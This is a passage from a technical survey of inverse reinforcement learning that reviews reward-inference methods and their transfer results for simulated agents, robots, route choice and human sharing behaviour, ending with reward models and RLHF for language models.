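3. Improve the policy a little by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward.

The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the objective. With its two labels swapped to fit the definition of D used here, it is

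min over π, max over D:  E_demo[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and λ sets how strongly training favours varied behaviour.

Suppose the driver turns right at the junction on 90% of her trips, while the learner turns right on half of its trips. The best discriminator gives a right turn 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64 and a left turn 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17, so the learner receives a reward of 1.03 for turning right and 0.18 for turning left. It starts to turn right more often, and the discriminator adjusts. Once the learner also turns right on 90% of its trips, the discriminator gives both turns 0.5, and the reward for each is 0.69.

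A successful run of GAIL therefore produces a useful policy, but its reward ends up constant and gives no guidance in a new environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rejected GAIL's discriminator as a reward for this reason. Saving an earlier version of the discriminator wouldn't help, because its scores reflect the mistakes the learner was making at the time.

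### How AIRL keeps a reward

Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the contest but builds a reward into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s) )

Here π is the learner's current policy. Its probabilities are already known, so training the discriminator adjusts only f. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires f(s, a) = log π(a | s). In the example, f is −0.11 for a right turn and −2.30 for a left turn, so f still reflects the preference for right turns.

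Unfortunately, this f is only the cloned policy written as a reward, and it would send the agent to the park after the city rebuilds the junction. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward to keep is g, which depends only on the state, while the other network, h, accounts for the potential shaping. Both turns at the junction have the same g and h(s), so the difference of 2.20 between them must come from the values of h at the places they lead to. With γ at 0.9, h must be 2.44 higher at the office than at the park. The driver has no further choice at either place, so f must be zero at both, which means g must also be 2.44 higher at the office. An agent that keeps g and discards h will head for the office whichever turn leads there.

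Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected.

### The altered maze and the disabled ant

To test transfer, Fu and colleagues trained simulated demonstrators on a known reward, withheld that reward from AIRL, and then used the inferred g to train a new policy in a changed environment.

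In the first of the two larger tests, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go left during the demonstrations and right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. A version of AIRL whose reward could also depend on actions failed to do so, even though it also practised in the altered maze. Its reward encouraged it to repeat the old path, which the wall now blocked.

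The other test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, so that it needed a different gait. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8 and didn't move forward. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice the score with AIRL's reward.

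When nothing changed between training and test, AIRL had no clear advantage over GAIL. Given 50 demonstrations, AIRL without the state-only restriction scored 1,238.6 on an ordinary ant, while GAIL scored 1,358.7. On a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 and GAIL scored 1,642.8. The state-only restriction that made transfer possible lowered AIRL's half-cheetah score to 891.9.

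Several later studies that used AIRL reported poor transfer. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attributed this to the reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the method. Some algorithms, such as PPO, learn only from what the current policy does, whereas others, such as SAC, also reuse older experience. Reusing experience makes learning faster but noisier, and they argued that the noise spoils the inferred reward. They therefore used PPO to infer the reward and SAC to train a policy in the new environment.

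They repeated Fu and colleagues' two tests and added harder ones, with more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. The combination performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all five tests. Inferring the reward with SAC worked poorly, and using PPO for both stages worked well only in the original maze. A cloned policy moved unchanged into the new environment also did worse than the combination.

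Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument for expecting this success fails. They take the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy, subtract the identity matrix, and argue that a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if the result has rank one less than the number of states. The first environment in the earlier example of warm and cold rooms meets this condition, yet the reversed reward fits the person's behaviour there perfectly. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, and they show that AIRL's transfer can depend on training choices unrelated to the demonstrations.

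### Guidance where nobody demonstrated anything

An inferred reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same but the agent starts somewhere new. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed this with an agent moving across an open plane towards a goal at the centre. Four demonstrations approached the goal from different directions. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward, high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low between them. This reward separates the demonstrator's states from the learner's, as the maximum entropy objective requires, but it doesn't show an agent that starts between the arms of the X which way to go.

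Their alternative, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy it produces. Each round has two parts:

1. The policy practises in the environment and takes one PPO step towards a higher total of the current reward.
2. The program compares the updated policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the recorded states. It then works backwards through the policy update to find how a change in the reward would have made the actions match better, and changes the reward accordingly.

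The second part uses the squared difference between actions, a standard measure of error in behavioural cloning. Unlike cloning, BC-IRL uses the demonstrations only to adjust the reward, and the policy learns from the reward alone. Because the policy explores, the reward has to be useful in states that the demonstrator never visited. On the plane, the learned reward formed a smooth bowl around the goal.

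Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points that didn't overlap with the old ones. With BC-IRL's reward, the agents finished 0.04 from the goal on average, compared with 0.53 for AIRL and 0.36 for a maximum entropy method that computed its objective exactly. Results for the two rival methods varied so much across three runs that their averages are imprecise. With three times as much training, the AIRL agent got within 0.08 of the goal. AIRL's reward therefore peaked in nearly the right place, but an agent learning by trial and error took very long to find the peak.

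A harder test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move its hand to within 10 centimetres of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, while the test targets came from larger cubes. About 5% of the largest cube lies inside the original one. The table gives success rates in percent.

| What the agent kept from training | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
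|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL's reward, with a new policy | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| AIRL's reward, with a new policy | 96 | 94 | 34 |
| BC-IRL's policy | 94 | 70 | 48 |
| AIRL's policy | 89 | 57 | 38 |
| GAIL's policy | 88 | 58 | 37 |
| Cloned policy | 86 | 56 | 35 |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between inferred rewards and cloning in new situations, and the rewards did better as long as the change was moderate. In the medium cube, even AIRL's reward led to 94% success, against 56% for cloning. The agents with rewards had the advantage of practising on the new targets, unlike the cloned policies. But in the largest cube, AIRL's reward did no better than cloning despite the practice, so the quality of the reward mattered too. The pattern was the same when Szot and colleagues excluded the original region from the tests, with success rates in the hardest case of 78% for BC-IRL's reward,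 34% for AIRL's and 39% for cloning.

All of these tests changed the starting points and targets but not the dynamics. BC-IRL learns a state-only reward, which Fu and colleagues' results suggest should help when the dynamics change, but success at reaching new targets is not evidence that it does.

### Rewards written as program code

A neural network's reward is hard to inspect, so *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a large language model write the reward as a short Python program instead. The language model is given some demonstrations and some random behaviour, and writes several candidate programs, each of which takes a state and returns a number. An evolutionary search then improves them. It uses AIRL's discriminator to score how well each program separates demonstrated states from the others, and picks mostly high-scoring programs to revise. For each revision, the language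 model receives the code and examples of states that the program scored badly. The search keeps the best programs and repeats. In some experiments, a policy is also trained on the best reward, and its behaviour is added to the examples of what the demonstrator didn't do.

On BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with tasks such as opening the right door, eight demonstrations per task were enough for the programs to distinguish demonstrated states from other states in held-out recordings. Policies trained on a single program for all the tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for policies trained on the true reward and 31% for GAIL, which had 2,000 demonstrations per task. Sapora and colleagues also designed a new task, matching doors, to be absent from the language model's training data. On this task, policies trained on the program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true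 reward and 20% for GAIL.

The comparison with GAIL favours GRACE in ways that the number of demonstrations doesn't reflect. GRACE's programs read a table listing the type and colour of the object in each cell, while GAIL's discriminator worked from images. GRACE's language model also contributes general knowledge about which tasks are likely, which acts as an informal prior over rewards. The programs were less impressive with simulated walking robots, where a state is a long list of numbers. GRACE scored up to 6,085 on the ant, ahead of GAIL (5,521) and AIRL (4,308), but at most 5,921 on a humanoid with many more joints, behind GAIL (6,521) and AIRL (6,512).

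Sapora and colleagues did not change the dynamics between training and test in these comparisons, so the results don't show whether the programs transfer better than networks. Since the search uses the same kind of score as AIRL, a shaped reward could score as well as the true one. But an engineer can read a program, unlike a network, and might notice, for instance, that it rewards turning right when it should reward reaching the office.

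### A new task from a few demonstrations

Learning from related tasks can also supply missing information. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a robot that has a few demonstrations of a new task and many of related tasks, but can practise only on the new one. The few demonstrations can't cover every position of the table, the objects and the arm.

Their method, MPG, combines two signals:

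reward = d(s, a) + λ[ p(s) − p(s′) ]

The discriminator d uses a demonstration of a task to classify whether a state and action belong to that task. It learns from all the tasks at once, with behaviour from other tasks and from the learner as counterexamples. The function p estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest demonstrated one. Training sets p to zero in demonstrated states and makes it as large as possible elsewhere, with the constraint that one step can reduce it by at most a fixed amount ζ. A robot that has strayed from the demonstrated states therefore receives some reward for each step back towards them.

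The p term is potential shaping with −p as the potential and no discounting, so it mainly guides learning, while d mostly determines what the agent should do. This addresses the problem Szot and colleagues found with AIRL. MPG learns p in the environment where the agent will act, so the shaping doesn't carry over old dynamics.

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on nine simulated tasks, including navigating a maze, stacking blocks and opening doors. The table shows average success for some of the methods.

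| Method | Practises on the new task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MPG | Yes | 81.2% |
| Cloning, with a demonstration as an extra input | No | 40.7% |
| GAIL | Yes | 35.9% |
| AIRL, trained on all the tasks | Yes | 26.1% |
| SQIL, which gives demonstrated behaviour a fixed reward | Yes | 14.4% |
| PEMIRL, which learns how to infer rewards across tasks | Yes, and on related tasks | 11.0% |

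MPG had the highest average on eight of the nine tasks, though its lead was uncertain on some. For example, it locked a door 57.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 31.8 points, compared with 52.0% for the best form of cloning. The older IRL methods did worse on average than cloning, even though they could practise. Liu and Zhang take this as a sign that, with few demonstrations and much variation, inferring a reliable reward can be harder than learning a policy directly.

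With 200 demonstrations of each new task, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks and the simpler methods averaged 70%. Liu and Zhang nevertheless say MPG has no clear advantage in that setting, because the demonstrations cover most of the situations that come up. In these experiments, inferring a reward helped most when demonstrations of the new task were scarce, but it needed plenty of data from elsewhere.

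### Adapting without inferring a reward

Most current robot policies are trained differently. They start from models trained on images and text, and add demonstrations from many robots, practice in simulation and feedback from real use, as *Physical AI* describes. Those that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements are called vision–language–action models. Because their training is broad, fewer situations are new to them, and when one is, engineers can often define success and let the robot practise.

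Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, tested this approach on a real robot arm. They collected 20 to 50 human demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as opening a drawer, and used them to generate 1,000 more per task in simulation. They trained the policy on both sets, then trained it further in simulation with a reward for completing the task. During this second stage, they also kept training it to predict the actions in the real demonstrations, so that it wouldn't learn behaviour that works only in the simulator. The table shows average success on the real robot for two existing models.

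| Model | Real demonstrations only | With simulated demonstrations | With practice in simulation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

The practised policy's performance also dropped less when Shi and colleagues used unfamiliar objects or started the arm from new positions. Visual variety alone doesn't explain the gain, because in a pick-and-place task, practice gave 81.3% success, while adding 1,000 visually altered copies of the demonstrations gave 67.2%. The evidence comes from one trained policy per condition, with as few as 20 trials for each drawer task.

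These experiments compare practice with further imitation. They include no agent that practised on a reward inferred from the same demonstrations, so they don't show how well IRL would have done. The simulated tests described earlier offer indirect evidence, because they usually included an agent trained on the true reward, which is what an engineer has when success is easy to state. On the disabled ant, AIRL's reward led to much worse performance than the true reward. Zhang and colleagues came close to the true reward's results with a better choice of algorithms, and GRACE matched them on several grid tasks. An engineer therefore has little reason to infer the reward for a task like opening a drawer. The case for IRL is stronger when the aim includes something nobody has managed to write down, such as how close to a person the arm should pass.

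A cloned policy can also respond to a changed environment by stopping. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) uses full demonstrations from the old environment and recordings from the new one that show the demonstrator's states but not the actions, like dashcam footage without the steering commands. The algorithm considers all the policies in a given class that agree with every recorded action. It runs one of them, uses a small group of the others as checks, and stops the agent as soon as any check would act differently. For example, if a car skids onto a verge where one policy would brake and another would steer, the agent stops because the data don't show which action is right.

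Goel and colleagues proved two guarantees for this method. The agent rarely stops in the old environment, and in the new one it performs almost as well as the demonstrator until it stops. With n recordings from each environment, both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times the data roughly halves them. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the length of the task. But the second guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the task. An agent that stopped immediately would satisfy it, and a large enough change in the environment may force the agent to do so.

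The basic version also assumes that the demonstrator would take the same action in the same state in both environments. This is reasonable if snow leads the car into unfamiliar positions, but not if the city swaps the roads beyond a junction that looks the same as before. Every policy that fits the recordings turns right there, so no check stops the car, and it drives to the park. Goel and colleagues extend their guarantees to demonstrators who behave differently in the two environments, but the guarantees weaken as the difference grows. Stopping and inferring a reward therefore suit different problems, and their theorems don't show which would work better when an agent faces both.

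## Tests on human data: route choice, sharing and robot tasks

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the true reward themselves, so they could score the inferred one exactly. With human demonstrators, they have to put the same people, or similar people, in a new situation and check whether those people do what the inferred reward predicts. This requires a second round of data collection, which studies with human data often omit.

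### Routes in Google Maps

In the largest of these studies, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues inferred the rewards behind drivers' route choices from trips made with the app's navigation. They used about 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, taken from different days in the same two weeks. Each of the 200 million states was a road segment, and an action was a turn onto the next segment. The known features of a segment included its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type.

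The researchers had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy, because every trip has its own destination and is in that sense a new task. The reward for using a road stays the same whatever the destination. A table of policies for every destination would need an entry for each of 40 quadrillion pairs of location and destination. With a reward, engineers can compute and store one number per turn in advance, and an ordinary route-search program can then find the best path for each request. A neural network that takes the destination as an input would avoid the huge table, but it would have to run at every junction of every requested route, which Barnes and colleagues considered too slow for many online services.

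Maximum entropy IRL adds up the exponentiated rewards of all paths to the destination. This takes a lot of computation on a large network, and because roads form loops, the sum can be infinite. For example, when the number of possible paths doubles with each extra road segment, the sum is finite only if each extra segment lowers a path's reward by more than log 2, or about 0.69. If the reduction is smaller, long looping paths outweigh the direct routes. Methods that compute only the single best path are fast and avoid this problem, but they work poorly when human choices are noisy.

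Barnes and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP). For each recorded trip, it does the following:

1. A standard shortest-path program computes the best total reward from each road segment to the destination, under the current estimate of the reward.
2. The method predicts a driver who chooses noisily among all the options for the next H turns and then follows the best path.
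3. It compares the roads this predicted driver uses with the roads in the recording, and adjusts the reward to shrink the difference.

With an unlimited H, RHIP becomes maximum entropy IRL, and with H = 1 it uses the choice rule of Bayesian IRL. With H set to 10, it gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may choose this way, weighing nearby options and approximating the rest. The evidence for that is slight, because RHIP matched only 0.23 percentage points more car routes than the next best IRL method. That difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

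The choice of reward function mattered far more. The table shows how often the recommended route exactly matched the driver's route for car trips in nine cities.

| How the route was chosen | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns | 42.7% |
| RHIP, reward a weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| RHIP, reward a neural network applied to road features | 46.3% |
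| RHIP, a separate number for each road segment | 49.3% |
| RHIP, neural network plus a separate number for each segment | 50.3% |

Worldwide, the last of these produced exact matches 49.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of about 16%. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

This study did measure what people chose, since every validation trip is a route that somebody drove. But the drivers had navigation switched on, and many were presumably following the app's suggestions, so some of what RHIP learned may reflect the existing route planner rather than the drivers' own preferences. The study compared RHIP with hand-written cost functions and other IRL methods, but not with a cloned policy. The validation trips also came from the same roads and the same two weeks as the training trips.

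Road features account for less than half of the improvement over hand-tuned penalties. The rest comes from rewards attached to individual segments, which a newly built road doesn't have. Some of these rewards correct map errors rather than reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which never closes. RHIP gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the error. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although posts blocked it, and RHIP gave it a large negative reward. Both corrections improve routes now, but would distort them if someone fixed the map or removed the posts.

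Barnes and colleagues also applied the reward learned in each region to other regions, and accuracy fell. They take this as a sign that drivers' preferences vary by region. But accuracy would likely also fall if each reward reflected local traffic conditions and map errors, and the test can't separate these explanations.

### When a reward carries over to another city

In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review research on how people choose routes and plan their days. They conclude that a learned reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than the opportunities in one city, the influence of a platform, congestion or faulty sensors.

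They illustrate the difficulty with a commuter who appears to avoid a tolled road. The commuter may dislike paying, may have to drop a child at school by a deadline, may lack a vehicle, or may not know the road is an option. The road may be congested with other travellers, or the commuter may have used it during a gap in the GPS record. A flexible reward function can represent any of these six explanations as a dislike of that road. But if the city abolishes the toll, only a commuter who dislikes paying has a new reason to use the road.

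Part of the remedy is to separate what people can do from what they want. Tran and colleagues recommend removing closed or forbidden roads from the available actions, because an agent with enough to gain will accept any finite penalty. They also recommend modeling errors in the recordings explicitly.

Tran and colleagues judge the evidence for transfer between road networks to be limited. Among the studies they cite, Zhao and Liang (2023) trained a reward on the GPS records of Shanghai taxis and predicted routes to destinations they had left out of the training data. This tested the reward on a new task and against actual routes, but the roads and the city were the same. Song and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards for daily activities from mobile-phone signals and tested how well they transferred between the study's settings. However, phone signals give only a rough idea of what people were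 doing, and there is little evidence on how well such rewards predict responses to real changes in transport policy.

They propose two stronger tests, which are to hold out an entire network, or to fit the model before a toll or closure and predict what people do afterwards without refitting. Todd and Wolpin's structural model passed a test broadly like the second when it predicted how the treated group in a field experiment would respond. Splitting trips at random is a much weaker test, because the same travellers, destinations and nearby roads end up in both halves. Barnes and colleagues split by date, which keeps most of this overlap.

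An agent with a perfect reward could still fail the closure test if it ignored other drivers. When the water main bursts under the ring road, thousands of people look for another way, and the detour that was quiet the day before fills up. The woman's dislike of stop signs hasn't changed, but a car that plans with the old travel times will choose badly. Tran and colleagues therefore want policy predictions to be based on traffic recomputed from everyone's combined choices.

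They suggest that cloning restricted to legal turns may be enough to predict the next turn in a stable network. They prefer IRL when the destinations are new, where the evidence for it is strongest.

### Sharing onions, then money

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, asked whether an agent could learn a group's sharing habits by observing its members. They recruited 300 US adults online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooking game used in research on teamwork. Two chefs work in adjoining kitchens, and each scores points for their own onion soups. The left-hand chef has onions near the stove, while the right-hand chef has to walk further for them. The left-hand chef can leave an onion for the other on a counter between the kitchens, but this takes time they could spend making another soup.

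Each participant first played the left-hand chef for 60 seconds. The other chef, which asked for help, was a computer program, but participants didn't know this. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the variation within each group was much larger than the difference between the averages. A reward fitted to a group is therefore little help in inferring what any one member values.

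Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. The groups still differed in how much they shared when Oliveira and colleagues controlled for gender, age and politics. But they trained the agents on each group's data without these controls, so the difference between the inferred rewards may partly reflect gender.

Oliveira and colleagues used 2,958 short recordings from this first round for training. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when the participant put it in their own pot or on the shared counter, and 476 ended in sharing. They used a version of maximum entropy IRL to fit a small neural network to hand-chosen features, such as the chef's position, whether an onion was on the shared counter, and whether the other chef had one. They trained one reward on each group and, for comparison, a third on the recordings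 that ended in sharing and a fourth on those that didn't.

They compared the rewards using a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step while sharing / average reward per step while cooking

Both averages use rewards rescaled from 0 to 1. If the steps averaged 0.6 on a sharing trip and 0.8 on a cooking trip, the ratio would be 0.75. The reward trained on Latino participants had a higher ratio than the one trained on White participants, and both ratios fell between those of the two comparison rewards. The ratio measures how favourably a reward function scores sharing, not how many onions an agent gives away. Because it averages over steps, it also leaves out how long each trip takes, which is the main drawback of sharing in this game.

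Oliveira and colleagues then made six new kitchens by moving the onions, the counters and the starting positions. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same in one. The agent trained on data from Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in all six, without further training.

No people played in the new kitchens, so nobody knows whether they would behave as the agents did. Participants in both groups might share freely when they give up almost nothing by sharing, and the difference between the groups might disappear. Oliveira and colleagues also didn't run a cloned agent. They accept that copying could reproduce each group's average behaviour in the original kitchen, but argue that a reward has the advantage of applying in new situations. Testing a clone in the six new kitchens would have checked that argument directly.

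Later rounds of the same experiment give reason to doubt that the first round revealed a fixed preference. In the second round, the participants played the disadvantaged chef, and the program either gave them onions or shared none. In the third round, the participants were back on the left. Those who had received help shared significantly more than they had in the first round, while the others shared about the same amount as before. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in the first round. None of the features recorded whether the other chef had been helpful, so the inferred rewards could not represent returning a favour.

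The most ambitious test applied the rewards learned from the kitchen task to a task about sharing money. At each step, an agent decides whether to keep its savings or give 1 unit to a poorer agent. Both agents have unpredictable expenses of 1 or 2 units per step and receive occasional salaries, which are between 5 and 15 units for the richer agent and only 2 for the poorer one. Oliveira and colleagues matched the features of the two tasks by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". Having the resource had a value of 1 for every agent. The other agent having it had a value of 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 for the one trained on White participants. Oliveira and colleagues also added a penalty of 1 point for running out of money.

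The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often, but this follows almost automatically from the set-up. The two agents faced the same planning problem and differed only in how much they valued the other agent having money. If a perfect planner puts more weight on one feature and everything else stays the same, it never ends up with less of that feature. The result therefore confirms that the planning worked, but doesn't show whether Latino participants would donate more than White ones.

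In the hand-matching, Oliveira and colleagues also chose between two motives that the recordings couldn't distinguish. Someone who leaves an onion on the shared counter may want the other chef to have onions or may value the act of giving. The inferred rewards were higher for Latino participants on both "other agent has onion" and "onion on bridge" (the bridge is the shared counter), but the researchers carried over only the first. A person who cares about the other's welfare stops donating once the other has enough, while a person who values giving continues. A similar ambiguity arose at the junction, where the recordings didn't show whether the driver's 9 points belonged to the turn or to the arrival.

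Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They studied two groups and one kind of behaviour in a simple game, and they designed the features for that game. The participants' pay didn't depend on their soups, so sharing cost them no money. The researchers also say that people should play the donation game to test the predictions. They note that the predictions might fail, citing evidence that Maasai men played a standard economic trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

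### A robot arm that carries things the way you like

A study at Delft University of Technology did collect people's own behaviour in the new settings. In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) had 14 people teach a robot arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle by moving the arm by hand along the path they wanted. The participants were aged 23 to 36, and six had used robot arms before.

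The reward was a weighted sum of features describing the height above the table, the distance from the obstacle, the side on which the arm passed it, and the speed both near the obstacle and away from it. After each demonstration, the robot updated its weights by the rule

new weights = old weights + α × (feature totals of the demonstration − feature totals of the robot's plan)

where α sets the size of the step. Maximum entropy IRL makes the same comparison, except that it uses the average over all paths where this rule uses the robot's current plan. The robot also had fixed objectives of its own, such as keeping the path short and avoiding collisions.

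The robot planned the path first and then the speed along it. When Avaei and colleagues considered optimising both together, preferences about path and speed interfered with each other. For example, a reward for moving fast made the robot take a longer path. Separate planning also let people demonstrate the path without worrying about their timing.

In the first experiment, participants chose their own preferences and demonstrated them in one scene. The robot then planned in two more scenes with different start, goal or obstacle positions. Most participants were satisfied without further demonstrations, and they rated the robot's first plan in each scene highly. One participant had a strict preference about height that the method failed to capture, and gave three rounds of feedback in the first scene. The ratings show that people found the plans acceptable, but a person may accept a plan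 they wouldn't have chosen.

Avaei and colleagues addressed this in their second experiment. They asked everyone to pass on the near side of the obstacle, stay far from it and keep the arm high, but let each person decide what "far" and "high" meant. The participants gave four demonstrations in every scene, but the robot learned only from the first scene for half of them and only from the third for the others. Their demonstrations in the other scenes showed what they wanted there. The table gives the average distance between each path and the participant's average demonstration, converted to centimetres. The two decoys were paths designed to violate one of the three preferences.

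| Path | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned with the inferred reward | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| First decoy | 26 | 19 | 26 |
| Second decoy | 29 | 29 | 20 |

Avaei and colleagues reported these errors as fractions of the distance from start to goal, and concluded that the method did slightly worse in the second and third scenes. In centimetres the error was the same in all three scenes, and the last two look worse only because their paths were shorter. Only the second scene was new for every participant. The 15-centimetre error there was a fifth of the distance the tomatoes had to travel, so the robot reproduced the general character of the path more than its exact shape. The participants still rated its paths clearly above the decoys.

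A decoy that is wrong by design is easy to beat, and the participants saw no path from a rival method. Avaei and colleagues compared methods in simulation, using one human demonstration and nine altered scenes. One rival, dynamic movement primitives, stores the shape and timing of a demonstrated movement and adjusts them to new start and goal positions, so it is closer to copying. It reproduced the original movement well, including the speed. In the altered scenes, only the IRL method kept slowing down near the obstacle, and it passed on the preferred side every time. The sharing study had no such comparison with copying, but this one relies on a single demonstration and a visual judgement of the results, with no human demonstrations in the altered scenes.

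The simulated example also shows that an inferred preference can match what the user wants without capturing the reason for it. The imagined user wanted the arm to pass on the near side because of a wall on the far side that the robot had no information about. The robot learned a preference for the near side. If someone moved the table so that the wall was on the near side, the inferred reward would steer the arm towards the wall.

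The person's preferences could also conflict with the robot's objectives. A strong preference for staying close to the obstacle could outweigh the collision penalty, so that the best-scoring path briefly hit the obstacle. Raising the penalty helped at first, but raising it too far began to override people's preferences about the path.

### Saying which features matter

Avaei and colleagues' method learned quickly because they had chosen a handful of relevant features in advance. A neural network that takes the full state as input doesn't need hand-picked features, but it easily overfits when there are few demonstrations. For example, if the arm happened to be far from both the laptop and the person in every recording, the network can't learn which of them mattered.

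People can often say which. In the driver's case, a remark like "I can't stand stop signs" would let the engineer disregard the bakery on the ring road. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2026), in *Masked IRL*, use such remarks to restrict what the reward can depend on. Their robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the positions and orientations of all of these. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", together with a description of the 19 numbers, and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. The training then minimises

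error in explaining the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

To compute the second term, the program adds random noise to one number the language model labeled irrelevant at a time and measures how much the reward changes. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes these changes. Because this is only a penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still override the language model's labels. If Hwang and colleagues had deleted the numbers instead, a single labeling mistake would have removed something important from the reward's inputs.

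The instruction and the demonstrations each supply information the other lacks. An instruction can mark the laptop's position as relevant, and the demonstrations help show how much distance the person wants. When someone says only "Stay away", without saying from what, a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests fuller instructions that would explain the detour. If the arm swung wide of the table, it might suggest "Stay away from the table". When several explanations fit, it returns all of them, and the training uses each one.

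For the simulated tests, Hwang and colleagues defined preferences over five features, such as the distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. Each feature could count in favor, count against or be ignored, which gives 242 preferences, excluding the one that ignores every feature. They report that, in simulation and on a real arm, Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language and demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. Because those methods also infer rewards, the figures measure the benefit of using language this way, not the benefit of IRL over cloning. In the simulations, the researchers could check the robot against the true preference because they had written it themselves. A real person may not think to mention something they care about, and the penalty would then discourage the reward from depending on it.

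## Learning rewards from human examples in language models

Hwang and colleagues used language models to help infer a reward for a robot, but engineers also infer rewards to train language models themselves. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In Sun and van der Schaar's formulation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. If the state is "The capital of France" and the action is "is", the next state is "The capital of France is". A demonstration is a person's written answer to a prompt. The reward function is unknown because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer.

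### Cloned answers and compared answers

In supervised fine-tuning, engineers take a model that has already learned to predict ordinary text and train it on prompts paired with good answers. Training raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the text before it. This is behavioural cloning, and it carries the same risk of drift, because the model is trained to continue the demonstrator's text but in use continues its own.

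Writing ideal answers takes people a long time, and most find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Engineers therefore collect comparisons and train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). They usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / ( exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) )

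This is the noisily rational rule with two options and β = 1, so training a reward model on comparisons is reward inference from choices. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The comparisons don't determine whether answers to one prompt score higher overall than answers to another, but this does no harm because the language model never has to choose between prompts.

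The engineers then use reinforcement learning to raise the model's average reward, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best policy for this combined objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / λ )

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the formula to express the reward as λ log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. Engineers can then fit the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

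### Why infer a reward if the dynamics never change

For robots and cars, the most persuasive reason to infer a reward was that an agent could combine it with new dynamics. This reason doesn't apply to language models, because their dynamics consist of appending a token, which works the same way in every conversation. But a reward may still generalise better to new prompts, and it can be used to train the model on its own outputs.

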